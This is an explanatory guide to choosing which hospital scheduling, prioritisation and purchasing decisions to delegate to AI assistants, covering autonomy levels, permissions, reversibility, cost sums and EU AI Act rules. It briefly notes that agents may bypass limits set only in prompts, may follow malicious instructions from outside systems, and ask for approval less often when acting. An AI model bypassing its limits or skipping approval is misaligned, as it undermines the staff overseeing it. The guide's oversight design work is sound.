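# Which operational decisions to give AI assistants: scheduling, prioritisation and commitments

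## What operational decisions are and how an AI assistant takes part in them

An operational decision is a recurring decision that keeps an organisation running, such as setting a roster, ordering a queue or confirming a delivery date. Staff make these decisions many times a day, mostly under rules that someone more senior wrote. The University of Twente's *A taxonomy for capacity planning decisions in healthcare* places the operational level beneath the strategic and tactical levels. In a hospital, deciding whether to open a second site is strategic, deciding how many cardiology clinics to run next quarter is tactical, and deciding who gets the 10.20 slot on Tuesday is operational.

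Organisations have begun to give AI assistants a role in operational decisions. An assistant might only look up a rule, or it might change a booking unsupervised, and the organisation has to decide how large a role to give it in each decision.

The examples here come from an invented general hospital, and all figures are illustrative. The hospital runs outpatient clinics, sets rosters for its nurses, receives referrals from family doctors, buys from outside suppliers and maintains its own equipment. Its staff make three kinds of operational decision that matter here. Scheduling means deciding when people, rooms and machines come together, as when a ward manager puts a nurse on Thursday's night shift. Prioritisation means deciding what to do first when there isn't time for everything, such as which of 40 cardiology referrals a consultant reads this morning. A commitment is a statement or act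 by which the hospital binds itself or leads someone to rely on it, such as confirming an order for infusion pumps.

Scheduling, prioritisation and commitments overlap. Moving a patient's clinic appointment is a scheduling decision, but it also prioritises that patient, because no other patient can then have the new slot. It creates a commitment too, because she arranges a day off work once she has the date in writing.

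### What an assistant consists of

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. It answers requests in ordinary language and may look up records or use software tools. Vendors often call the more active assistants "AI agents", but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term. It quotes OpenAI, which stresses systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, and Anthropic, which stresses models that direct their own processes and use of tools. A hospital that buys an "agent" can therefore infer little from the name about what the product will do. In a study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent summarise, participants were uncertain about their own role, and some misjudged when they had to take over.

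The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists several parts of an AI assistant. Besides the model, an assistant has instructions, the standing text that sets out its job and limits ("offer only slots within the interval the consultant has asked for"). It usually also has some memory or a link to outside sources of knowledge. In a step called retrieval, the software fetches the records or rules relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input, so that the reply can quote the hospital's booking policy. Tools connect the assistant to other systems, such as the clinic diary. Controls limit what it may see and do, and logs record what it did.

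Tools can let an assistant read information from a system or write information to it, and organisations control the two with separate permissions. As IMDA points out, an agent that can only read a database cannot alter it. If an assistant with read access to the clinic diary wrongly reports that a slot is free, a clerk may still notice the error. If the assistant also has write access, it can book a patient into that slot, and the transport desk, the clinic nurse and the patient then all act on the mistaken booking. Read access also carries risks, since an assistant with access to patient records can disclose them to the wrong person.

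Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, further divide writes into those that are easy to undo, such as a pending note that a caseworker can still amend, and those that are hard to undo, such as a final submission or a payment. In the hospital, a provisional booking belongs to the first kind, and a letter in the post is closer to the second. They add that reversibility depends on the action itself and that a manager's approval does not change it, which organisations easily miss.

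Denying an assistant permission to edit the diary is a stronger safeguard than a written instruction not to touch it. IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through system controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt. Some newer assistants operate a computer through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would, and can do whatever a person could do at that computer. The hospital has to limit what these assistants can do by restricting the accounts they log in with.

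### Four stages and five roles

Engineers were asking how much work to give machines long before language models existed. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can gather information with little human help while a person makes all the choices. The researchers judged a design first by its effects on human performance, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of bad decisions. Human performance came first because they thought automation changes people's work, and can add new coordination tasks, rather than simply reducing it.

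Later researchers have doubted how well such models predict behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree that these models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The stages are still a good way to divide up a task, but they are a poor basis for predicting how a booking clerk will treat a recommendation.

An assistant can take one of five roles in a decision, and the roles cover more of the four stages as they go up:

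- Retrieval means finding and quoting existing records or rules without proposing what to do.
- Drafting means writing a text that a person checks before anyone uses it.
- Decision support means recommending, ranking or scoring options that a person then chooses between.
- Acting with approval means preparing an action that the software carries out only after a named person consents.
- Acting alone means carrying out an action within set limits, with human review afterwards if at all.

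In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent, and can take over any part. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and executes. An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle or a consequential action. An observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency stop.

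The two lists do not line up exactly:

| Role of the assistant | Stages it covers | Permission it needs | Closest user role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Gathering | Read | Operator |
| Drafting | Gathering and some analysis; a person has chosen already | Read | Operator or collaborator |
| Decision support | Gathering, analysis and part of choosing | Read | Operator or collaborator |
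| Acting with approval | All four, with a person's consent before the last | Write, after consent | Operator to approver, depending on how much needs consent |
| Acting alone | All four | Write, within limits | Observer |

Acting with approval covers the widest range of autonomy. If a clerk must approve every change, the assistant has little autonomy on this scale, however much it prepares. If the clerk sees only the changes that the software flags as consequential, the assistant is making most of the decisions, and someone has to trust the software to flag the right ones. Feng and colleagues consider it an open problem how an agent can reliably determine when to ask. "A human approves it" can describe either arrangement, so a buyer should find out which one is on offer.

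### One appointment, five roles

A patient rings the hospital because she can't come to her cardiology follow-up on Tuesday. Her consultant has written that she should be seen within six weeks. She needs a scan before the appointment and hospital transport to get there. She also mentions that she has been a little breathless since the weekend, which isn't in any record.

In the retrieval role, the assistant looks up free slots and any rule that applies when the clerk asks. It lists three slots and quotes the consultant's note. The clerk compares the slots with the scan date, hears the remark about breathlessness and puts the patient through to a nurse, agrees a date, and changes the diary. The clerk must also remember that the search may have missed something, such as a second note.

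In the drafting role, the assistant comes in after the clerk has chosen a slot. It writes the confirmation letter, and the clerk checks the date, the building and the instruction to bring a list of medicines before sending it. The assistant didn't choose the slot, but if the letter has the wrong date and the clerk misses it, the hospital has still told the patient to come on that date.

Decision support changes the clerk's task more than it may appear to. The assistant now compares the slots with the note, the scan and the transport timetable, and recommends the Thursday of the following week. Its comparison leaves out the breathlessness, because nobody typed it in. The clerk still chooses the slot and makes the booking, but is now judging a ready-made answer and needs to know enough about the case to see why it might be wrong.

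When the assistant acts with approval, it prepares the diary change and the message to the patient, and shows the clerk the old slot, the new slot and its reason. The software makes the change and sends the message only after the clerk confirms under their own name. The clerk now makes only one judgement, perhaps in a few seconds, based on whatever the screen shows.

Finally, the assistant acts alone. The patient texts at nine in the evening to say that she can't make Tuesday, has been a bit breathless and could do any day next month. The assistant finds a slot within the six weeks, moves the appointment and replies, all within its limits. A manager wrote those limits beforehand, a supervisor reads a sample of the log afterwards, and somebody can switch the assistant off. But no person reads about the breathlessness that night unless the limits require the assistant to send any message that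 mentions a symptom to a nurse. IMDA gives meeting scheduling as its example of an action that is easy to reverse, yet elsewhere in the same document warns that wrong medical appointments may affect a patient's health. Both points are right, so the hospital has to score each decision by the harm an error would do, rather than by the name of the task.

### Why capability does not settle permission

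The same model could have filled all five roles in the appointment example. Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request constant, and change only the part the user plays. From this they argue their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. They use a worked example rather than a trial on real staff, but the example is enough to show that even a very capable model can be made to wait for a user's confirmation before it acts.

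Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned a similar idea into a procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent is technically able to do, which sets an upper limit. They then decide how much of that to authorise, based on impact, reversibility and who will answer for the result. The paper compares this to how employees may be able to do a task but still have to ask before doing it. The company applied the procedure to a data engineering agent, rated it high on capability and deliberately gave it a lower level of autonomy. Because the company is describing its own system, the paper shows that an organisation can work this way, but not that doing so prevents errors. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the lower three of their five levels, which go up to supervised action.

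An assistant's autonomy can't be separated completely from what it is able to do. Safin and Balta argue that in regulated settings autonomy and reach are coupled, because the less a person is present to correct mistakes, the less the assistant should be able to touch. By this reasoning, an assistant that checks the clinic diary every night for clashes and posts a list could reasonably run with almost no supervision, since it only reads the diary. The hospital would want far more supervision over one that resolves the clashes itself. Feng and colleagues also propose a test for autonomy that is a little at odds with their own claim. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set score. The least help that suffices determines its autonomy level. This seems to measure how much help the agent needs, which is close to measuring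 its capability.

Even so, a high capability score leaves out most of what the hospital needs to know. Suppose the hospital moves 500 appointments a week and the assistant gets 99 per cent right (illustrative figures). That is five errors a week, and the percentage doesn't show whether an error means a patient has to ring back or misses a heart check. A better model would also still lack any facts that nobody recorded.

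As an assistant becomes more capable, human approval can also become a weaker check on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine misses. IMDA considers it a bigger concern as agents become more capable. A clerk who has confirmed 200 correct changes in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. If the clerk stops reading the changes, the assistant is in effect acting alone rather than with approval, though nobody at the hospital decided that it should.

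IMDA accepts, however, that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and Feng and colleagues allow that human intervention may make the result worse in some tasks. A hospital that requires a signature for everything uses up staff time and, quite possibly, gets careless signatures. But it needs evidence about a particular decision to know that people add nothing to it, and at the start it has none. Early deployment is the period before an organisation has enough error data of its own to justify relying on the assistant for a given decision, so it runs separately for each decision. After two years of letting an assistant draft appointment letters, the hospital may know very well how often the letters are wrong, but it is still in early deployment when it first asks the same assistant to propose a nurse roster.

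## How to sort decisions by the harm an error would do

A hospital with no error data for a decision can still work out what an error would do, and can limit the assistant's role on that basis. The procedure has five parts:

1. List the operational decisions that staff make, with rough monthly volumes.
2. Split each decision into steps, such as finding the record, comparing options, choosing one, entering it and telling people.
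3. Apply exclusion tests, which close some steps to the assistant whatever the benefit.
4. Score the remaining steps by the likelihood of an error and the harm it would do.
5. Give each step the highest role that its score allows.

The result is a ceiling, and the hospital can start below it.

Splitting a decision into steps matters because an error can be harmless in one step and harmful in another. A bad search for free slots wastes a minute of a clerk's time, while a wrong message to the patient may cost her a day's pay. Safin and Balta describe administrative work as a chain of steps from intake to notification, and argue that the chain is only as good as its weakest step. Speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck leaves patients waiting just as long.

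The list may also include steps that don't need an assistant, such as sending a reminder text that copies a date from the diary. IMDA notes that ordinary rule-following software serves some tasks better. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, suggests that organisations consider cutting low-value processes altogether.

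### Exclusion tests

The hospital can ask four questions about each step, and a "yes" to any of them is a fail:

- Does the law reserve the decision for a person, or restrict automating it?
- Could one error seriously injure someone before anybody noticed it?
- Could the step bind the hospital to something it can't afford or can't get out of?
- Would the person responsible be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one without redoing the work?

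If a step fails, an assistant can't be used on it for decision support, to act with approval or to act alone. It may still retrieve information and write drafts if a person would catch a mistake before anyone relied on it. Zheng and colleagues' procedure at ExxonMobil has a similar limit. Reviewers lower the agent's permitted autonomy until they can accept the risk. If they can't accept it even at the lowest level, the company redesigns the application instead of deploying it.

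If the assistant wrongly marks an infusion pump that has come back from repair as fit for use, a nurse connects it to a patient, and the first sign of trouble may be a wrong dose. Releasing the pump fails the second test. An engineer can still ask the assistant to find the pump's service history, as long as they check that the serial number matches.

The cyber security agencies are stricter, advising organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out almost anything involving patient records. The agencies are worried about attackers as well as honest mistakes, which probably explains some of the strictness. A hospital that uses agentic AI for more than they advise should at least be aware that it is departing from their advice.

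### The factors to score

IMDA's framework treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. Five factors affect how bad the result would be: the tolerance for error in that line of work, the agent's access to sensitive data and to outside systems, the range of actions it can take, and how easily someone can reverse them. Another five affect likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, reliance on an outside supplier, and the complexity of the whole system. Outside systems appear on both lists because an agent can leak data to them and pick up malicious instructions from them.

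IMDA illustrates reversibility by contrasting a meeting, which is easy to reschedule, with an email to someone outside the organisation. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, as entering into a contract or sale does. The hospital can rebook a budget meeting that the assistant put on the wrong day. But if the assistant accepts a quote for twelve infusion pumps, the supplier may be entitled to payment even if the hospital deletes the order from its own system.

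Autonomy is awkward to score because the hospital is still deciding how much to give the assistant. The simplest solution is to leave autonomy out of the step's score, then check whether the assistant's proposed role makes an error too likely.

IMDA says its list isn't exhaustive, and a hospital should add who bears the harm from an error. The hospital pays when the assistant it chose orders too many gloves, but when the assistant gives a patient the wrong date, the harm falls on her, and she had no say in the choice. Such harm is easy to underestimate because it never appears in the hospital's accounts.

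The hospital should also ask how soon anyone would notice an error. A clerk spots a double-booked room the same morning, but a referral placed too low in a queue may go unnoticed until the patient arrives in the emergency department. A hypothetical fault that causes five wrong bookings a week would affect 65 patients if it went unnoticed for 13 weeks.

Unlike IMDA, the Government of Canada combines its factors into a number. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives each automation project a percentage score that places it in one of four impact levels, each with its own required safeguards. A total makes projects easy to compare, but it also means several reassuring answers can offset one alarming answer, which is a good reason to apply the exclusion tests separately.

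### A company that sorted its IT tickets

IMDA's framework includes a case from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI agents for finance, personnel and IT systems. Dayos replaced the software that handled its own staff's IT requests, or tickets, with an agent built on its product. Before the agent went live, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the tickets into three tiers.

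| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix; an engineer signs off before anything runs |
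| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing |

This account comes from Dayos, which has a product to sell. The company reports that the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rates. In a May press release, Dayos (2026) repeated that Tier 1 holds 60 per cent of tickets, and in June it announced that the agent was resolving 60 per cent of Tier 1 tickets autonomously. If both figures are right, the agent closes 36 per cent of all tickets without an engineer.

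Some of the sorting is debatable too. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent lets the wrong person into a folder, that person may still remember what they read after the access is removed. The person who confirms the agent's proposal is also the one who asked for the access, so the confirmation is a weak check.

The agent also reads each incoming ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is. If it mistakes a permission change for a routine request, it may bypass the engineer. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test built on 156 invented scenarios, every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was acting than when it was only judging a proposed action. Because the scenarios are invented, the results can't show how often this would happen in a hospital, but they add to the case for fixing the roles in software.

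### The expected-loss sum

For the steps that pass the exclusion tests, the hospital can estimate a monthly loss:

expected loss = volume × error rate × share uncaught × cost per error

The factors above help to estimate each term. Severity, reversibility and the effect on other people are part of the harm an error would do. Complexity and exposure to outside systems raise the error rate, and the share of errors that go uncaught depends on whether anyone would notice them in time.

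To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the hospital sends 2,000 reminders a month, 1 per cent of them are wrong, nobody catches the errors, and each one costs £5. The expected monthly loss is 2,000 × 0.01 × 1 × £5, or £100. Suppose it also releases 40 pieces of equipment a month after repair, with the same error rate and no errors caught, and each wrong release costs £500,000. The expected monthly loss is 40 × 0.01 × 1 × £500,000, or £200,000. This is 2,000 times the loss from reminders, even though the hospital sends 50 times as many reminders as it releases pieces of equipment. If engineers caught 95 per cent of the wrong releases, the remaining loss would still be £10,000.

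The £200,000 is a monthly average. At a 1 per cent error rate, about two months in three would pass without a wrong release, and each of the others would cost £500,000 or more. At 0.1 per cent, the hospital would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing no errors in a three-month trial, and might well conclude that the assistant was safe.

Two steps can also have the same expected loss but risk very different kinds of harm. A hundred £5 mistakes a month cost £500, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a £5 million disaster costs the same on average. The hospital can absorb the small mistakes in an ordinary budget, but the disaster may be a patient's death, and savings elsewhere in the hospital don't compensate the family.

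An average error rate is even more misleading when errors share a cause. If an assistant sends 2,000 reminders a month, an error rate of 1 per cent could mean 20 wrong reminders every month, or a faulty instruction that makes all 2,000 wrong in one month out of a hundred.

The exclusion tests therefore have to come first. If equipment release were included in the calculation without them, a manager could make it look acceptable by assuming an error rate of one in a million or by offsetting the loss with a generous estimate of saved staff time.

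The error rate is the least certain number in the calculation during early deployment, because the hospital has to guess it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes organisations in high-stakes fields as unwilling to delegate on an average estimate. They want evidence that makes them highly confident delegation is safe. The hospital can roughly match this caution by multiplying its best guess by ten and checking whether the role still looks acceptable. Ten is arbitrary, but reminders pass this test easily, since a 10 per cent error rate would cost £1,000 a month. The paper also notes a drawback of such caution, which is that an organisation learns less about the tasks it doesn't delegate.

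### Eight hospital decisions

The table applies the procedure to one step from each of eight decisions. The judgements are illustrative, and another hospital could reasonably judge some steps differently.

| Step | What an error would do | When someone would notice | Can staff undo it? | Exclusion tests | Highest role in early deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an appointment reminder | Patient comes at the wrong time | By the day of the appointment | Yes, with a second message if in time | Pass | Acting alone |
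| Write the letter for a date that a clerk has chosen | Patient goes to the wrong place or on the wrong day | When the clerk checks it, or on the day | Yes, until it is in the post | Pass | Drafting |
| Move a routine follow-up at the patient's request | Patient loses a suitable slot or waits longer | Within days or weeks | Partly | Pass, if messages about symptoms go to a nurse | Acting with approval |
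| Propose a ward's nurse roster | A shift is short-staffed or a nurse overtired | When the manager checks it, or on the shift | Yes, until publication | Pass | Decision support |
| Reorder gloves under an existing supply agreement | Hospital has too many or too few | On delivery | Mostly, perhaps for a fee | Pass, with a cap on quantity | Acting with approval |
| Confirm an order for infusion pumps | Hospital owes money for the wrong equipment | On delivery or invoice | Only if the supplier agrees | Fail: binds the hospital | Drafting |
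| Rank cardiology referrals by urgency | A seriously ill patient waits too long | Perhaps after months | No | Fail: serious harm before anyone notices | Retrieval |
| Release repaired equipment for use | A device fails on a patient | When it fails | No | Fail: serious harm before anyone notices | Retrieval |

The gloves and the pumps are both purchase orders, but the glove agreement already fixes the supplier and the price, which limits how large an error can be. The referrals would also fail the fourth test, because a consultant could spot a misplaced letter only by reading all 40, which is the work the ranking was meant to save.

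### Actions that are reversible only on paper

A "yes" in the table's undo column can easily be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. The person or system undoing the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. The change must be undone before any outsider sees it or acts on it.

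Suppose the assistant misreads a patient's message and moves her appointment from Tuesday to the following week. The diary's history still shows the old slot, so the record exists. But ten minutes later a clerk gives that slot to another patient, and the hospital can't return it to the first patient without taking it from the second. The first patient has also read the message about the change and told her employer. The action therefore fails two of the three conditions, even though the software has an undo button.

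Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a small experiment with text files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased any work a colleague had added since. A more careful method merged the two versions when the changes were in separate paragraphs and stopped for a decision when they overlapped. The experiment used made-up files and no real users, but the finding also applies to a shared diary, where restoring an earlier version can harm whoever changed it next.

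The hospital can offer the patient compensation, such as an early slot in another clinic. That may be enough, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can do serious harm before any compensation arrives, so judging whether an action is reversible doesn't replace judging how severe the harm could be. A hospital also shouldn't count on the assistant to repair the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to reverse earlier decisions was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

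Safin and Balta suggest having the agent write to a pending record that takes effect only later. Here, the hospital could hold the old slot until the patient confirms the new one. In the meantime, the move is properly reversible, but nobody else can use the old slot.

People also disagree about what is reversible. One of the two researchers, working with an AI, rated 148 software tools for reversibility. Only 75 of the ratings matched those already in the project's register, and 67 were more pessimistic. This suggests that the answers aren't obvious, though it doesn't measure accuracy, because the researcher approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches. Two people at the hospital could score each step separately and use the more cautious answer until they agree.

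### Small steps that add up to a large decision

Splitting a decision into steps can hide the harm it could do, because each step may look harmless on its own. Suppose the assistant summarises a referral letter, proposes an urgency label, suggests a clinic and offers the patient the next slot for that label. A clerk approves each step. Together, the four steps determine how long the patient waits, a decision the hospital meant to keep from the assistant.

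Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the summary leaves out a fainting episode, the label and the slot will look right to a clerk who has read only the summary. If, for illustration, each of the four steps is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, about 8 per cent of patients will have an error in at least one step. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock.

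Spending adds up in the same way. Twenty orders of £450 are each under a £500 limit, yet together they commit the hospital to £9,000. A limit on the monthly total for each supplier would catch this.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes one such chain, in which several agents share the work of approving payments or updating records. When something goes wrong, nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it. The guidance recommends controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself.

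After scoring the steps, the hospital should follow each chain to its final effect and apply the exclusion tests again, treating the chain as one step. If the chain fails, a person has to make the central judgement from the original records, not from the assistant's summary.

### What exclusion costs

People must do any step the assistant is kept out of, and they also make mistakes and can't answer every call. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even when a system's aims don't fully match the organisation's, provided the system is accurate enough or can handle enough extra cases. The argument assumes ideally rational decision-makers, but its basic point applies to a hospital with unanswered phones. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) adds that checking takes attention as well as wages, so a reviewer who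 rechecks reliable work has less attention for fragile work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the trade-off into a formula for the cost of each action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can have the lowest cost. In the worked examples, the best unreviewed share is 78 per cent when the harm is about a third of the review cost, 8 per cent when it is four-fifths, and zero when it is greater than the review cost. The formula is conceptual and not based on data, and it leaves out delay and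 the errors that reviewers miss.

The hospital can include both by also calculating the expected loss of the present arrangement, then adding the cost of staff time and delay to every option. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates its cost per case similarly, charging more for a decision that goes to a person and adding a penalty for errors. Suppose the hospital receives 400 requests a month to move routine follow-ups. An uncaught wrong booking costs £60, and a slot wasted because nobody handled the request in time costs £100. All the figures are illustrative.

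| | Clerks only | Acting with approval | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Share uncaught | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Expected loss from errors | £240 | £288 | £576 |
| Staff time | £1,200 | £400 | £100 |
| Wasted slots | £4,000 | £1,500 | £500 |
| Total per month | £5,440 | £2,188 | £1,176 |

On these figures, leaving the work to clerks is by far the most expensive choice, even though they make the fewest errors, but a higher cost per error can reverse that order. Letting the assistant act alone is cheapest only while a wrong booking costs less than about £270. Between £270 and about £4,100, it is cheapest to have the assistant act with approval, and above that, to leave the work to clerks. A wrong date may well cost £60 for a routine physiotherapy check, but could cost thousands in a clinic that monitors heart failure.

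The assistant's error rate is still a guess, so the tenfold check applies. At an error rate of 30 per cent, letting the assistant act alone would cost £6,360, more than the clerks cost now. Letting it act with approval would cost £4,780, which is still an improvement. The table of eight decisions therefore allows the assistant to act on this step only with approval.

A step that has failed an exclusion test stays with people even if the sum favours the assistant, but the sum can show what the hospital loses by keeping them in charge, and perhaps that it needs more of them. The decision is harder when people are already doing the step badly. If overworked consultants overlook urgent referrals, excluding the assistant might injure more patients than using it, and a sum built on guesses can't settle the matter. The hospital would need a silent trial, in which the assistant works on live cases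 but nobody sees or uses its output until someone has scored it. The hospital could then compare the assistant's errors with the consultants' on the same referrals before any patient depended on the assistant.

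## Which decisions about people the law restricts

One of the exclusion tests is whether the law reserves a decision for a person or restricts automating it. The rules that matter most here protect workers and patients, so an order for gloves passes easily, though whether it binds the hospital depends on contract law. For decisions about people, the result depends on where the hospital is. UK law applies in Leeds and EU law in Dublin, and some American states have their own rules.

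The effect of human approval differs greatly between these laws. The main restriction in European data protection law does not apply if a person genuinely makes the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, however, a tool can stay in a heavily regulated category even if a person approves everything it produces.

### The AI Act's high-risk uses

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. One way into that class is Annex III, a closed list of uses. Three entries matter to a hospital:

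- Point 4(b) covers decisions on the terms of someone's work, promotion or dismissal. It also covers allocating tasks by a worker's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers.
- Point 5(a) covers judging, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare.
- Point 5(d) covers classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priority, and triaging emergency patients.

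High-risk uses remain legal. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk solely by its intended purpose. Adding a person to approve the output doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't change the classification.

Whether a system used at work is high-risk depends largely on what it uses to choose between people. The European Commission counts punctuality, ratings and response times as behaviour or traits, but not stated availability, a required qualification or distance from the job. *Employment*, the Commission's page of worked cases, includes a retailer's scheduler that ranks staff for each shift by lateness, missed shifts, declined offers and ratings. Staff near the bottom may get fewer shifts and less predictable hours, and the scheduler is high-risk. Some small decisions by managers, such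 as moving a lunch break within a shift, fall outside point 4(b).

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk under point 5(d), which covers emergencies. It also classifies as high-risk a tool that alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call in the queue, even though the call-taker decides how to respond. Tools that schedule medical appointments or estimate recovery times to manage beds fall outside point 5(d).

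### The exemption for preparatory work

Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the company that developed the system, exempt one that would otherwise be high-risk. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- improve the result of finished human work, such as the wording of a report;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the original judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
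- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The European Commission wants a narrow reading of all four. A tool that ranks documents, or labels some as more useful, does more than a narrow procedural task. One that recommends an outcome in a particular case is no longer preparing. The Commission's examples put some very similar tasks on opposite sides of the line:

| Area | Outside the list or exempt | High-risk |
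|---|---|---|
| Shifts and tasks | Assigning work by stated availability or a required qualification | Ranking workers by punctuality, declined shifts and ratings |
| Recruitment | Finding interview times that suit both sides | Scoring applicants' answers to decide whom to interview |
| Healthcare benefits | Telling a case handler an applicant's age | Answering the case handler's legal questions about that applicant's case |
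| Emergency calls | Transcribing a call and picking out keywords | Listening for signs of an emergency to help classify the call |
| Preventive care | Identifying people who need it, if this doesn't affect their access | Checking who is eligible for screening and suggesting invitations |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting which nurses will call in sick is profiling, but grouping staff by age may not be.

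Splitting the work between several tools doesn't avoid the rules either. The European Commission treats the tools as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, and applies the same principle to agents that work together. If an assistant summarises an application, scores it and passes it to a second assistant for a recommendation, the summary can't be exempted on its own.

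A provider that relies on the exemption must still write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, simplified the registration but kept both duties. A hospital can therefore ask a supplier that claims the exemption for its written assessment.

### Where preparing ends and deciding begins

The European Commission's draft guidelines leave much open to legal dispute. The Commission writes that a system meeting one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of its risk, but also that the conditions must be read in light of a broader requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. For example, it exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, but only because the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. If the case handler stops opening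 the reports, the summary may start to determine the outcome.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) treats the four conditions as exhaustive, so a listed system that meets none of them apparently gets no exemption, even if it seems harmless. It also calls the line a fine one, since a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt, but a tool that works out the qualifications itself is not. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* puts more weight on material influence, and warns that a system may be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the decision. The two readings will usually give the same answer, but they could differ for a listed tool that has very little influence but meets none of the conditions.

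The treatment of rosters is also disputed. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* lists shift-scheduling algorithms among the tools that the Commission presumes to be high-risk. That seems too broad, since the Commission's draft excludes task allocation based only on availability or a required qualification. But the Commission also gives the example of a public administration that uses a system to assign doctors and teachers to posts by test scores, preferences, vacancies and seniority, and it classifies that system as high-risk because the result affects people's working conditions and careers. A lawyer could argue something similar about a roster that decides who gets the better-paid nights, even if it uses only availability.

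The Commission's guidelines are not yet final. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that they don't bind anyone and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. National authorities are still likely to follow them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, and advises anyone who departs from it to keep a record of their reasons.

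### What the Act requires, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, although assigning a reviewer doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. Before using a high-risk system on its workforce, it must tell the affected staff and their representatives. It must also tell people, including patients, when a system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about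 them.

A hospital can take on the provider's much heavier duties without developing anything. Data Protection Report explains that this can happen when an organisation uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or builds an agent for one. A ward manager could put the hospital in that position by pasting attendance records into a general assistant and asking who deserves the Christmas shifts. A provider has to assess and document the system's risks, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it, which few hospitals could do for a chatbot.

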